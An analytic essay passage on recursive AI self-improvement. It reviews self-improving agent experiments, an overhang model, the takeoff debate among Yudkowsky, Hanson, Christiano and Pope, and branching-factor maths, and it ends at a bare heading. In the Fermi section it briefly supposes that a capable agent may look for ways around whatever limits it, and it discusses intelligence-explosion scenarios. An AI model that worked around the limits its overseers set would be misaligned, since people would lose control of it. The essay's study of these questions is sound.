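An early experiment in self-improvement shows that even the first gain can be out of reach. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) wrote a short "improver" program that prompts a language model for better versions of a piece of code and keeps the one with the highest score. They ran the improver on its own source code, then did the same with each new version. They scored each improver by how well the code it produced solved a small puzzle about finding a pattern in noisy strings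 of bits.

With GPT-4, the average score rose over one to three rounds. With the weaker GPT-3.5 it fell, and only 12% of 25 runs gained at least 3%. The average also fell with Mixtral, an open model, though more gradually. These models are long out of date, but GPT-3.5's failure is still instructive because it began with the higher score (65%, against 61% for GPT-4). One of its ideas was to replace random strings in the code, which did little harm to short puzzle solutions but damaged the longer improver program. Its puzzle score was therefore a poor guide to whether it could take the next step. Zelikman and colleagues likewise note that, with GPT-4, an improver that does better on other tasks is not necessarily better at improving itself.

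*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares an improver that changes with one that doesn't. The system is named after a theoretical design in Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines*, in which a program may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is beneficial. Such proofs are impractical for real AI systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* uses tests instead. An agent edits its own scaffold, the new agent takes a coding benchmark, and every agent that can still edit code joins an archive. The system then picks a parent for the next edit, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.

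The researchers ran 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet doing the editing. On SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14% to 38% on the subset used in the run, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The agents had learned to replace part of a file instead of the whole file, for example, and to make several attempts and choose the best. The researchers then removed parts of the system:

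| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent does all the editing | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the original agent did all the editing, scores rose at first but soon levelled off. Letting the editor improve added about ten points and made the edits more reliable, with 51.3% of the new agents still able to edit code, compared with 32.5% when the editor was fixed. Three repeats of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap on that benchmark.

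The archive mattered at least as much. The path to the best SWE-bench agent included two edits that lowered the score, at rounds 4 and 56, and a system that always edits its best agent would have abandoned that path. Without an archive, a bad edit also damages the agent that has to make the next edit, so continued improvement is harder than the step condition suggests.

However, the improver included a separate model, OpenAI's o1, that never changed. It read the records of failed attempts and proposed what to fix. The loop also started from a deliberately simple agent with two tools, so human engineers had already taken many of its early steps. The best agent roughly matched openly available human designs on SWE-bench but did not match the best closed ones.

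Self-improvement can combine with outside help, such as a newer model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped in, the original scaffold scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the evolved one scored 59.5%. On Polyglot, though, an evolved scaffold raised the same model's score only from 35.6% to 36.8%. Some steps that help one model apparently help another very little.

### How much better the improver gets

Later systems have higher reported scores. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists results of 56.7% and 78.3% on a 60-task selection from SWE-bench, but the systems used different models, so the figures don't show how much the loops contributed. One successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, addresses the mismatch between doing tasks well and improving well. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that the machine estimates an agent's potential from the performance of all its descendants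 rather than the agent's own score.

*Hyperagents* provides the most direct test. A hyperagent consists of a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that can edit both the task agent and itself. The researchers first let hyperagents improve at predicting which research papers a conference would accept and at designing rewards for robots. They then froze the meta agents and gave each one 50 rounds to build an agent for an unfamiliar task, which was to grade solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They ran each version five times and compared medians.

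The original meta agent raised the score by 0.0, while the evolved hyperagents raised it by 0.630. Transferring only the evolved meta agent raised it by 0.620, and transferring only the evolved task agent raised it by 0.100. The skill that transferred was therefore mostly skill at improving agents, which must carry forward for one gain to lead to the next.

The gain is less impressive than its size suggests. The starting grader scored zero because its answers weren't in the required format, and correcting that early on was enough to raise the score to a respectable level. The evolved meta agents reliably made this correction, while the original meta agent usually didn't.

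Zhang and colleagues also let hyperagents keep modifying themselves for 200 rounds on the grading task. Those with earlier experience reached 0.640 and those without it reached 0.610, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Experience helped at the start, but there is no good evidence that it led to a higher final score. The researchers say their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement.

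Effects were smaller in two other experiments from 2026. In *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026), agents rewrote themselves for ten generations using records of their own earlier edits, without seeing any benchmark results. Letting the editor evolve, instead of having the original agent make all the edits, raised the average SWE-bench score by 1.7 points with GPT-5.6 models and 2.9 points with DeepSeek models. On a test of 120 tasks, these gains equal about 2 and 3.5 tasks. One of the two GPT lines scored slightly higher when the original agent made all the edits.

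The edits in the GPT lines may help explain why the effect was small. In the last three generations, every change concerned tools for reading records of past actions. Such tools are useful to an agent studying its own edits, but they may do little for one fixing somebody else's software.

*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) describes a cleaner comparison. Two improvers, the original and a rewritten version, worked on the same system with the same budget and hidden test data. The rewritten improver gained about 50% more per round and reached a total gain of 20 points 1.5 rounds sooner. Its gains fell below 1.5 points in round 5, while the original's did so in round 4. In the ladder model, the better improver increased g(n) but added only one useful round.

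### Where the gains level off

AIDE², a system from Weco AI, produced one of the longest runs of accepted improvements. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how an outer agent rewrote the code of an inner agent that works on AI research tasks. The system kept a rewrite only if it raised the inner agent's grade on data hidden from that agent. Every version had the same budget and used the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, so a better grade couldn't come from a larger budget or a different model.

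Over eight days, AIDE² accepted 7 of 99 proposed rewrites, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. Two further runs accepted only two and four rewrites. The final agent also matched or beat the human-built one on four benchmarks that were not used in the selection, though an earlier version did better on two of them.

The accepted rewrites were numbers 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. After two quick successes, each improvement took between 8 and 22 proposals, and the last 14 proposals produced none. This is consistent with a shrinking margin for improvement, but seven accepted rewrites are too few to rule out luck.

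A more basic problem with reading the run as a climb is that the human-built agent, using Claude Opus 4.7, wrote all the rewrites. Each accepted version became the next program to edit but did none of the editing, so no gain had to make the system able to produce the next one itself. When Srikanth and colleagues used an evolved agent as the editor, it found further improvements. But the results were too noisy to show whether it was a better editor than the human-built agent, and more runs were too expensive.

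A plateau in any of these loops can have several causes. One is the fixed model, since better instructions and tools can improve its results only so much. Another is that the test may no longer reveal progress. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026), which describes a loop that retrains the model itself, warns that a plateau may mean either this or that the ability is exhausted. When gains stall, its system switches to a finer diagnosis, then to harder problems, and then to related tasks, while a fixed test keeps tracking the original goal.

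The experiments therefore support the fairly narrow claim that an improved scaffold can make an agent better at making further improvements, by an amount that ranges from barely measurable to substantial, and that the gains then usually shrink. They provide much less evidence about a loop that trains new models, because training would allow further kinds of improvement that these systems weren't permitted to attempt.

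### The introspection threshold

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, propose a deeper reason for the stalls. Von Neumann suggested that machines below a critical size can build only simpler machines. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang hypothesize that language models face a similar threshold, and that to cross it they need introspection, the capacity to simulate their own operations and the changes they might make to themselves.

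The argument starts from von Neumann's conclusion that a machine that copies itself needs two parts, the working machine and a description of it. Kleene's second recursion theorem, a result in mathematical logic, guarantees that a program can likewise obtain and use its own description. The simplest example is a quine, a program that prints its own source code. Zhang and colleagues use the theorem to construct a program that simulates itself, which gives it a basis for examining changes before making them. They also prove that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary change is an improvement.

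The paper then reviews the evidence on current models and finds only "quasi-introspection". Models can monitor some of their own behaviour, but there is no evidence that they have complete access to their workings or full authority to change them. On this view, self-improvement below the threshold stays partial, depends on outside support or gets worse over time. It cites models that stop improving after a few rounds of self-criticism, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's dependence on external benchmarks.

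The claim is more cautious than the word "threshold" suggests. The paper calls introspection only a candidate necessary condition within its formal setting, and it presents its claim that current models fall short as an assessment of their architecture, not a consequence of the theorem. It also acknowledges that nobody has a single measure of a language model's complexity on which to mark such a threshold.

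There are good reasons to doubt that self-improvement depends on introspection. Human researchers improve language models without being able to simulate them in their heads. They change something, train a model and test it. An AI system could build a successor the same way, even if it understood its own workings no better than people do. Complete self-knowledge might make this process far more efficient without being necessary for it.

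The undecidability result also doesn't show that machines are more limited than people. It rules out a method that works for every possible change, but a researcher only needs to recognise enough of the good ones. *Goedel Machines* similarly argues that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, humans can't do much about it either.

The stalls also have simpler explanations, including fixed models, narrow tasks and poor feedback. The paper treats the loss of variety when models train on their own output as a separate cause of decline, which would affect even a system with a perfect model of itself. It also distinguishes weak from strong self-improvement by whether the improvement mechanism has itself improved. The transferred meta agents in *Hyperagents* showed such an improvement without access to the inner workings of the models they ran on.

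A better test would compare systems with similar coding skill but different access to their own workings, and measure how much each one improves. If the systems with more access kept improving after the others had stopped, that would support the hypothesis. At present, the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in the Self-Taught Optimizer is better evidence of a threshold, and ordinary programming skill seems enough to explain it.

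## The domino model: how one improvement can set off others

The size of the first push hardly matters in a row of dominoes, whereas the size of each gain matters on a ladder because a system climbs using the ability it has already gained. Real dominoes show how a tiny cause can have a very large effect, and what has to be in place beforehand.

### Where a domino gets its energy

In 1983 Lorne Whitehead, a physicist at the University of British Columbia, described a row of 13 dominoes, each larger than the one before. According to Futility Closet's *The Bigger They Are* (2022), the first was less than 10 mm high, and he nudged it with a piece of cotton. The last was 64 times as tall. The nudge supplied 0.024 microjoules, and the last domino released 51 joules, about two billion times as much.

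People usually quote the result as a rule that a domino can topple another one and a half times its size. Van Leeuwen's *Domino Magnification* (2013) gives that factor for the demonstration, but the measurements work out to slightly less. The height grew 64-fold over twelve steps, or about 1.41 times per step. At 1.5, the last domino would have been 130 times as tall as the first. The factor can be higher in principle. Physics World's *How many dominoes will topple a cathedral tower?* gives van Leeuwen's theoretical limit as 2, for ideally spaced dominoes that slide past one another without friction and never slip on the floor.

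The energy released in a domino chain was stored when someone stood the dominoes up. Van Leeuwen calls the difference in energy between an upright domino and a fallen one the "fuel" of the effect. The chain continues because, as Physics World explains, a falling domino releases far more energy than it takes to tip its larger neighbour.

The stored energy grows with the fourth power of height, so each of Whitehead's dominoes released about four times as much energy as the one before. By the same rule, the first domino held about 3 microjoules. The cotton supplied less than 1% of that amount, and the dominoes supplied all the other energy.

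According to van Leeuwen's *The Domino Effect*, the first push affects the speed of a long row of identical dominoes only near the start, and the speed then settles into a steady pattern. If research works like this, a brilliant first improvement leads to much the same result as a mediocre one, provided that both are enough to start the chain.

### Overhang, the stored energy of research

The nearest equivalent in AI research to a row of standing dominoes is an overhang, a stock of improvements that existing hardware and knowledge allow but nobody has yet made. Chip engineers, mathematicians and the people who wrote the text that models learn from have done the work that makes these improvements possible. One discovery can then lead to much more progress than the effort behind it would suggest.

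Part of the stock may be unused hardware. A reader's comment on Yudkowsky's essay *Hard Takeoff* (2008) quotes a passage about computers having advanced so far beyond AI theory that getting the theory right could produce "a huge, discontinuous jolt". If an AI needs only a small part of the available hardware, it can immediately run many more copies of itself, or a larger version. This was a more natural worry in 2008, when nobody knew how to use a warehouse of computers to build a capable AI. Developers now put as much hardware as they can into training and running models, which leaves less of it idle.

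Other improvements need only an idea. Laboratories had been training models with the wrong balance between model size and training data. Once researchers found a better balance through experiments, the same hardware produced better models. This was one of the easy gains that AI research has already used up.

A cascade that runs on an overhang ends when the stock of improvements already within reach runs out. Suppose that 40 such improvements each make AI software 5% more efficient, and that each one leads researchers to the next. Software becomes about seven times as efficient, whether the cascade takes a week or five years. After that, progress falls back to the rate at which people and new hardware bring further improvements within reach. Halfway through, software is about 2.7 times as efficient, but an observer can't tell from the record of progress that half the stock is gone. If those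 first 20 improvements arrived faster and faster, the observer could easily mistake the cascade for one that sustains itself.

A chain of improvements could keep going if some of them added to the stock of improvements left to make. A comment under Yudkowsky's essay *Recursion, Magic* (2008) describes many important innovations as "changing the range of things that can be changed". Automated experiments might be an example, if they made it worthwhile to test thousands of small design choices that no researcher had time for before. The comparison with dominoes fails here, because a falling domino doesn't stand another one up.

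Nobody knows how large the current overhang is. Researchers could estimate a past one by running today's best methods on chips from five years ago and comparing the results with those achieved at the time. The estimate would be too high, since some of today's methods rest on knowledge that nobody had then. Researchers also can't use this approach to estimate the current overhang, because they would need the methods of five years from now.

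### How the pieces connect

Even with plenty of stored energy, the chain can break. Take a chain of 20 links and suppose that each link passes the push on with a probability of 95%. How often the whole chain falls depends on the arrangement:

- In a single line, every link has to work. The chain completes with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%.
- With two independent routes at every link, a link fails only if both routes fail, which happens 0.25% of the time. The chain completes with probability 0.9975^20, or about 95%.
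- If every link needs two pushes to arrive, a link works only 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, of the time. The chain completes about 13% of the time.

The gaps between the arrangements are large at other levels of reliability too:

| Chance that each push gets through | Single line | Two routes at every link | Two pushes needed at every link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 82% | 1.5% |
| 95% | 36% | 95% | 13% |
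| 99% | 82% | 99.8% | 67% |

A chain with two mediocre routes at each link does at least as well as a chain with one very reliable route at each link. Counting the routes past each obstacle can therefore be as useful for predicting whether a cascade will go far as measuring how reliable each route is.

Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) describes what appears to be a single sequence in AI development, in which improvements in Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, led to better coding agents, which led to better autonomous agents. Jack Clark of Anthropic argues that the likely next step is an AI that designs and trains its own successor. The success of the earlier steps is weak evidence that this one will follow, because people tend to recount sequences that continued and forget those that stopped early.

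Sometimes either of two advances is enough to make the next improvement possible. A laboratory that needs a better model to continue, for instance, might get one from a more efficient training algorithm or from cleaner data. In other cases neither advance is enough alone, as when training a much larger model requires both the chips and a method that keeps training stable at that size.

Yudkowsky and Soares raise a more extreme version on the If Anyone Builds It website. Human intelligence may have needed many factors at once, each of them "good enough", and AI might similarly lack only one, perhaps long-term memory. Needing many factors at once makes a long cascade unlikely, but it can also make a delayed one larger. While one factor is missing, researchers may keep improving the others with little visible effect, building up an overhang of improvements that all take effect at once when the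 missing factor arrives.

The figure for two routes depends heavily on the routes failing independently. Suppose each route still works 95% of the time, but a shared cause, such as a chip shortage, blocks both routes at any given link 4% of the time. The chain then completes only about 44% of the time, not much better than a single line.

The chance of completing the chain also depends on where the routes meet. If two laboratories each work through all 20 links without sharing anything, the chance that at least one finishes is about 59%. If they share results after every link, so that a success by either lets both continue, the chance is 95%. A second attempt at a failed link helps as much as a second route, as long as its chance of success is independent of the first attempt. Real research therefore breaks off less easily than a row of dominoes, since people can retry a failed step.

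The arrangement of the dominoes also affects how quickly they all fall. Harvard's *Mechanical Linear Amplifier*, a lecture demonstration, uses 325 dominoes in 25 rows, with one domino in the first row, two in the second and so on. All of them fall in a couple of seconds. On a second board, 330 dominoes that topple one row at a time take about 20 seconds. The first board is faster because many of its dominoes fall at once.

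### Cascades, cycles and insights

Unlike dominoes, successive improvements in AI may be different kinds of things, such as a faster chip followed by a better way to check proofs. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, distinguishes three ways progress can jump, which differ in how alike the successive events are.

In a cascade, one development leads to another of a different kind. Farming made people settle, settled life led to regular trade, trade led to records of debts, and the records led to writing. Farming also produced surpluses and cities, which let some people spend their whole lives on one subject. Yudkowsky thinks this specialization did more for the growth of knowledge than the hundredfold rise in population, because a hundred farmers who occasionally think about a problem can't do the work of one specialist.

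The force behind a cascade doesn't have to increase. Yudkowsky compares this to someone who walks at a constant rate and falls up the stairs, with each stumble making the next more likely. He admits that predicting what will cascade seems very difficult.

A cycle feeds its output back in as input and repeats the same transformation, as a nuclear reactor does when neutrons from one splitting atom split others. This regularity makes a cycle much easier to calculate. Yudkowsky concedes that self-improving AI won't be this regular, because a programmer can't apply the same improvement to the same line of code over and over, but he thinks one could still average over many different improvements. He also complains that economists study repeatable production and have little to say about where discoveries come from. A later note in the essay acknowledges that economists do study this in endogenous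 growth theory, which is closely related to Jones's equation for research progress.

An insight makes a whole range of problems easier to solve. Yudkowsky's main example is Newton's calculus. He also compares insight to the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, which could make far more kinds of protein than it was making when it evolved. Suppose a researcher has 100 days and each problem takes 10, so she can solve ten. If she first spends 50 days on an insight that cuts the time to one day per problem, she can solve 50. The insight is closer to one wide domino that hits a whole row than to a chain, because none of the 50 solutions causes another.

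One insight can lead to others, but repeating the same insight doesn't produce further gains. For example, nobody can repeat what Newton did and get a calculus twice as powerful. If AI progress depends mainly on insights, past gains are a poor guide to the next one, because each insight opens a different range of problems, which may be large or small.

### From chimpanzees to humans

There is one well-known case in which intelligence itself may have cascaded. Yudkowsky uses it in several essays, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

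1. The human and chimpanzee lines separated only about six million years ago, the figure that Woods and Hare (2009), in *Out of Our Minds*, give, and the two species still share about 95% of their DNA.
2. Natural selection did not speed up in the human line. It kept working on brains in the same way as before.
3. The brains it produced are similar to those of chimpanzees. They have the same main parts but are three or four times larger.
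4. Humans can nevertheless do things, such as fly to the moon, that are completely beyond chimpanzees.
5. So steady, modest changes to a brain can produce an enormous jump in what its owner can do.
6. AI systems are also improving through modest changes, so they may jump too.

A small difference in design can make a large difference in performance. Yudkowsky illustrates this in *Surprised by Brains* (2008), a dialogue between two observers who have never seen intelligence before. The sceptic argues that if chimpanzees share 95% of our DNA, they should be 95% as good at using ideas, a conclusion Yudkowsky intends to be absurd.

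The dialogue offers several explanations for the jump. Learning might compound as a child grows up, or a slightly better capacity for abstraction might let a mind search much faster. A single missing piece might have made a new kind of ability possible, or there might have been many changes, each leading readily to the next. Only the last explanation is clearly a cascade. We can't tell from the evidence on chimpanzees which is right, but the difference matters for AI because a single missing piece would produce one jump, while a cascade could continue.

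In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky says only that the difference between humans and chimpanzees "lightly suggests" a critical threshold. He is cautious because the two lines separated long enough ago for a good deal of complex change, so the jump might have required a great many improvements that we can no longer see individually.

The final step, from brains to AI, is the weakest. According to a note on the If Anyone Builds It page, language models grew about a thousandfold in four years, from GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to an unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. That is five fourfold increases, each comparable to the growth from a chimpanzee's brain to a human's. The models got much better, but no single fourfold increase obviously produced a gap in ability as large as the one between chimpanzees and humans. The threshold may be higher, or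 parameters may be a poor comparison for brain size. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that nobody knows what the thresholds are or how close AI is to them.

### Hanson: many small innovations, widely shared

Hanson, who debated these questions with Yudkowsky in 2008, agrees that inventions lead to other inventions. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes his view using a chain from gears to the steam engine to the railway, which many people built over a long period. Hanson expects such a cascade to spread across a whole economy, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did, without any single inventor or machine getting far ahead of the rest.

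He doesn't expect perfectly smooth progress either. *Hard Takeoff* mentions his proposal that human progress is a series of exponential periods, each with a shorter doubling time than the last. On that view, AI could bring much faster growth without one system outgrowing everyone else.

A comment under *Surprised by Brains*, almost certainly Hanson's, argues that useful genes can hardly cross from one species to another, so chimpanzees couldn't copy an important improvement to the brain when the ancestors of humans came upon it. Human inventions, by contrast, spread by imitation and communication, which limits how far ahead the first inventor gets. The barrier that made chimpanzees fall behind may not exist between two AI companies.

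Yudkowsky answers in the same discussion that an AI explosion would come mostly from the AI rewriting its own mind, and a person can't install an improved brain algorithm. This explains why people might fall behind but not why other AI systems would, and a later commenter presses him on that point.

Hanson has the stronger argument when AI systems are built along similar lines and their developers publish their methods. But his reply also requires rivals to copy improvements as fast as new ones are discovered. The faster ability grows, the further a rival falls behind during a delay of a few months, and secrecy would lengthen the delay. His reply also doesn't address whether the field as a whole accelerates, only who leads it. In the example of the two laboratories, sharing results made the chain much more likely to complete.

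### Christiano: what evolution was selecting for

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, accepts that human progress was abrupt but attributes this to how evolution works. Evolution selected for individuals who left more offspring, not for the ability to build on other people's knowledge. That this ability would eventually let humans take over the planet had no effect on selection beforehand, so chimpanzees never came under much pressure to develop culture. When culture became useful enough for selection to favour it, large gains were available almost at once.

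In other words, evolution had let an overhang build up. AI developers select for usefulness all the time, so they should collect such gains as they become available and progress should be more continuous. (Continuous doesn't mean slow. Christiano still expects AI to advance much faster than most people outside the field do.)

Suppose we bred monkeys for many generations, always choosing those that seemed to have made the most progress towards a technological civilisation. Christiano would expect them to improve fairly smoothly. Someone who thinks culture is nearly useless below a certain level of intelligence would expect little progress for a long time, then a leap.

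Knowledge might suddenly start to accumulate when copying becomes slightly better. If each generation copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the first failure comes after ten generations on average. At 95% it comes after 20, and at 99% after 100, so each further percentage point of accuracy adds more generations than the one before. But catching a fish is easier to teach than building a house. Easy skills would start to survive long before hard ones, so the total stock of knowledge could still grow gradually.

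Another answer to Christiano is that people also miss things. AI developers might spend years pursuing the wrong ideas while an overhang builds up, as they presumably did before each of the field's big surprises. Christiano's defenders reply that evolution had a worse problem, because it wasn't selecting for intelligence at all, whereas developers are. This seems right, and it is a good reason to expect AI's jumps to be smaller than the human one. It doesn't show how much smaller, because developers can only select among designs that somebody has thought to try.

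### Pope: the knowledge that animals lose

In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, machine-learning researcher Quintin Pope estimates how much potential evolution had left unused. A "sharp left turn" is a sudden surge in capability. Pope starts from the fact that animals learn all their lives but lose nearly everything they learned when they die, because only genes pass reliably to the next generation. Human culture partly solves this problem, because people can teach some of what they know.

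Pope supposes that a brain updates itself twice a second and that a generation lasts 20 years, which gives about 1.2 billion updates per generation, compared with one for evolution. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn enters the culture, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes do. The figures are rough, and they depend on one update in a brain being worth at least as much as one step of evolution. But even if they overstate the advantage a hundredfold, culture would still be about a thousand times faster.

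On this account, individual brains improved smoothly and the surge came when knowledge began to outlive the people who had it. Pope argues that AI training has no comparable bottleneck because developers put most of their computing power into training one large model, rather than throwing away the results of billions of learning steps before each small design change. He doubts that OpenAI used as much computation in total to tune GPT-4's design as it did for the final training run.

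Similarly, developers usually train each new model from scratch, but reusing the computation from earlier models would save only a modest amount, because each leading model uses several times as much as the last. If every model used ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier models combined would have used only about 11% as much computation as the newest one. Even perfect reuse would fall far short of the factor of 100,000 in Pope's estimate for culture.

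Pope's explanation is more specific than a simple comparison of chimpanzees and humans, and it gives a good reason not to expect a jump of the same size. But it doesn't explain why culture took off in humans and not in chimpanzees. If brains had been improving smoothly, some fairly small improvement must have made cumulative culture possible. A smooth change in brains would then have had a sudden effect, as Yudkowsky's argument requires, though through culture rather than through smarter individuals.

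Yudkowsky and Soares suggest on the If Anyone Builds It page that AI may also have a bottleneck that humans never had, because it has poor long-term memory and can't keep learning. A language model that spends an hour working out how a company's software fits together usually keeps none of it for the next task unless someone saves the notes. If so, a great deal of learning is lost every day, and a system that could keep it might improve abruptly. The improvement would be less abrupt if developers already recover much of that learning by training new models on records of old ones at work.

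Pope describes two ways AI might take off quickly. AI systems could collect their own training data, or they could contribute to AI research, in which case progress would speed up sharply around the time they contribute more than people do. He expects either jump to be smaller than the human one and easier to study in advance, since researchers can already experiment with both processes. But he points out that humans have never been able to change the design of their own brains. Their rise involved no feedback loop of the kind that AI research might have, so we can't use it to estimate how strong such a loop would be.

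## The multiplication factor: how many further improvements each one causes

In the domino model, the outcome depends on the multiplication factor, k, which is the average number of further improvements that each improvement causes. The term comes from nuclear physics, but it applies to any chain in which events cause more events of the same kind.

### Fermi's pile

In a reactor, a splitting uranium atom releases neutrons that split other atoms, which release more neutrons. nuceng.ca's *Chain Reactions* (2004), a set of teaching notes, defines k as the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. A reaction is subcritical if k is below 1, critical if k is exactly 1, and supercritical if k is above 1. A critical reactor runs at constant power, which is usually what its operators want.

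Yudkowsky introduces k in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* with the example of the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team built at the University of Chicago. On 2 December 1942, the team pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of the pile in stages. After each stage, the neutron count rose and then levelled off. Before the final stage, Fermi predicted that the count would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, growing about 16,000-fold before the team shut the pile down.

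The pile had reached a k of only 1.0006. At that value the neutron count takes about 1,155 generations to double, which is about two minutes because a generation lasted a tenth of a second on average. Generations were that long because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, from the decay of fission products. Without these delayed neutrons, k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. If the other neutrons, called prompt neutrons, had reached 1.0006 by themselves, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

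Fermi had calculated beforehand that k would pass 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks. Someone who had only the record of neutron counts would have expected them to level off in the last stage, as they had in the others. Nobody can do Fermi's calculation for AI research, and Yudkowsky says he intends the example as a simple process to start from, not as an argument by analogy. He also points out that a capable agent may look for ways around whatever is limiting it, whereas uranium bricks don't push the control rod back out.

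Another difference is that improvements to AI change the conditions for later ones, by providing new tools and using up easy ideas, so k can rise or fall during a cascade. Fermi's neutrons barely changed the pile during those 28 minutes.

Yudkowsky sketches what three ranges of k might mean for AI. In the "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1. He supposes that performance grows only with the logarithm of the work invested. With natural logarithms, a million units of work would yield a gain of about 13.8. Adding those 13.8 units to the original million would yield a further gain of about 0.000014, so k, the ratio of the second gain to the first, would be about one in a million.

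In the "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1. The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades, and in this scenario AI contributes to that growth and gradually raises its rate. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, though he notes that Hanson hasn't confirmed it. In the "intelligence explosion", *prompt* k is well above 1, meaning that an AI can reinvest its gains quickly, for example by rewriting its software, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. Yudkowsky treats all three scenarios as points on a spectrum that combines several separate variables into one.

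### How long a cascade gets

Suppose k stays constant. The first improvement causes k more on average, those cause k² more, and so on. If k is below 1, the expected total, including the first improvement, is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

The expected total is 2 improvements at k = 0.5, 10 at k = 0.9 and 100 at k = 0.99. When k is near 1, a small error in estimating it therefore changes the expected total a lot. If we know only that k is between 0.9 and 0.99, the expected total could be anywhere from 10 to 100.

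Cascades also vary widely in length around the average. Suppose the number of further improvements each improvement causes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern when there are many possible follow-ups and each has a small, independent chance of happening. At k = 0.9, 41% of improvements cause no others. More than half of all cascades contain at most two improvements, but a few very long ones bring the average up to ten.

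A subcritical loop can still speed up research a great deal if people keep supplying new ideas. If people make 20 original improvements a year and k is 0.5, the field eventually makes 40 a year. If k is 0.9, it makes 200. In both cases progress settles at a steady, higher rate, just as Fermi's count levelled off because stray neutrons kept starting short cascades. Progress would fade if people stopped contributing.

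If k is above 1, the expected total has no limit, but a particular cascade may still die early. Let q be the probability that it does. A cascade dies out only if every improvement that the first one causes starts a cascade that also dies out. For the Poisson distribution, this gives

q = e^(−k(1−q))

At k = 1.5 the solution is about 0.42. Other values of k give the following:

| k | First improvement causes nothing | Cascade eventually dies out |
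|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 41% | 100% |
| 1.1 | 33% | 82% |
| 1.5 | 22% | 42% |
| 2 | 14% | 20% |
| 3 | 5% | 6% |

At k = 1.1, about four in five cascades stall, so one stalled cascade is poor evidence that k is below 1. It also isn't much reassurance, because a field gets many attempts. If 20 improvements start independent cascades at k = 1.1, the chance that all of them stall is about 2%.

### Improvements of different kinds

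So far every improvement has been of the same kind. Suppose instead there are two kinds, better research tools and better models. Each improvement to tools causes an average of 0.5 more improvements to tools and 0.9 to models. Each improvement to models causes an average of 0.5 more to models and 0.4 to tools. On its own, either kind would fade after an expected total of two improvements.

Now start with 20 improvements to tools and 30 to models. In the next round there are

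- 20 × 0.5 + 30 × 0.4 = 22 improvements to tools
- 20 × 0.9 + 30 × 0.5 = 33 improvements to models.

Both numbers have grown by 10% and will do so again in the next round. The combined k is therefore 1.1, although neither kind could sustain itself alone. Other starting mixtures settle towards the same proportions and growth rate. When both kinds have the same k on their own, the combined k is that value plus the square root of the product of the two cross-effects. Here that is 0.5 + √(0.9 × 0.4) = 1.1.

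Someone who measured each kind of improvement separately would find two fading processes and could easily conclude that the whole process fades. The combination is also fragile. If better tools became half as helpful to models, so that 0.9 fell to 0.45, the combined k would drop to about 0.92. If better tools stopped helping models entirely, k would drop to 0.5, regardless of how much tools still gained from better models.

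### Estimating k for a real improvement

For a particular improvement, one can estimate k by working through five questions:

1. Does it feed AI research at all? A model that answers customers more politely may help researchers only by earning money for chips.
2. How much of the gain passes on? Cheaper experiments produce few extra discoveries if researchers are already too busy to analyse the results they have.
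3. What would have happened anyway? Only the additional discoveries count towards k. The ones that researchers would have made without the improvement don't.
4. How large are the gains it causes? A breakthrough that leads to one trivial correction hasn't reproduced itself.
5. How long does the advantage last? It ends when somebody else would have found the same improvement, or when a newer method makes it irrelevant.

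In an example with invented numbers, a new method lets everyone in a field run 10% more experiments. The extra experiments are less promising than the ones researchers had planned, so they yield only 5% more discoveries. The field was making 20 discoveries a year, so it now makes 21. Suppose the extra discovery is as useful as the original method. If the method's advantage lasts a year, k is 1. If somebody else would have found the method six months later, the advantage lasts six months and k is 0.5.

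The calculation multiplies the rate at which an improvement causes others by how long it keeps doing so. Reactor physicists have an equivalent definition of k, the rate at which neutrons appear divided by the rate at which they are lost (nuceng.ca). An advantage that lasts six months is lost at a rate of two per year, so dividing one extra discovery per year by two gives the same 0.5.

The value of k depends heavily on numbers that are hard to know. If the extra experiments yield between 2% and 8% more discoveries, and the advantage lasts between six months and two years, k could be anywhere from 0.2 to 3.2. The duration is especially hard to estimate because it depends on when someone else would have had the same idea.

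The extra discoveries may also come from a limited stock. If the field would have made a discovery next year anyway, the new method has only brought it forward. The discovery still counts, but its advantage lasts just a year, and the field has one fewer left to find. If the stock is limited, a k estimated while easy discoveries are plentiful will be too high for the later part of the cascade.

### Why size matters

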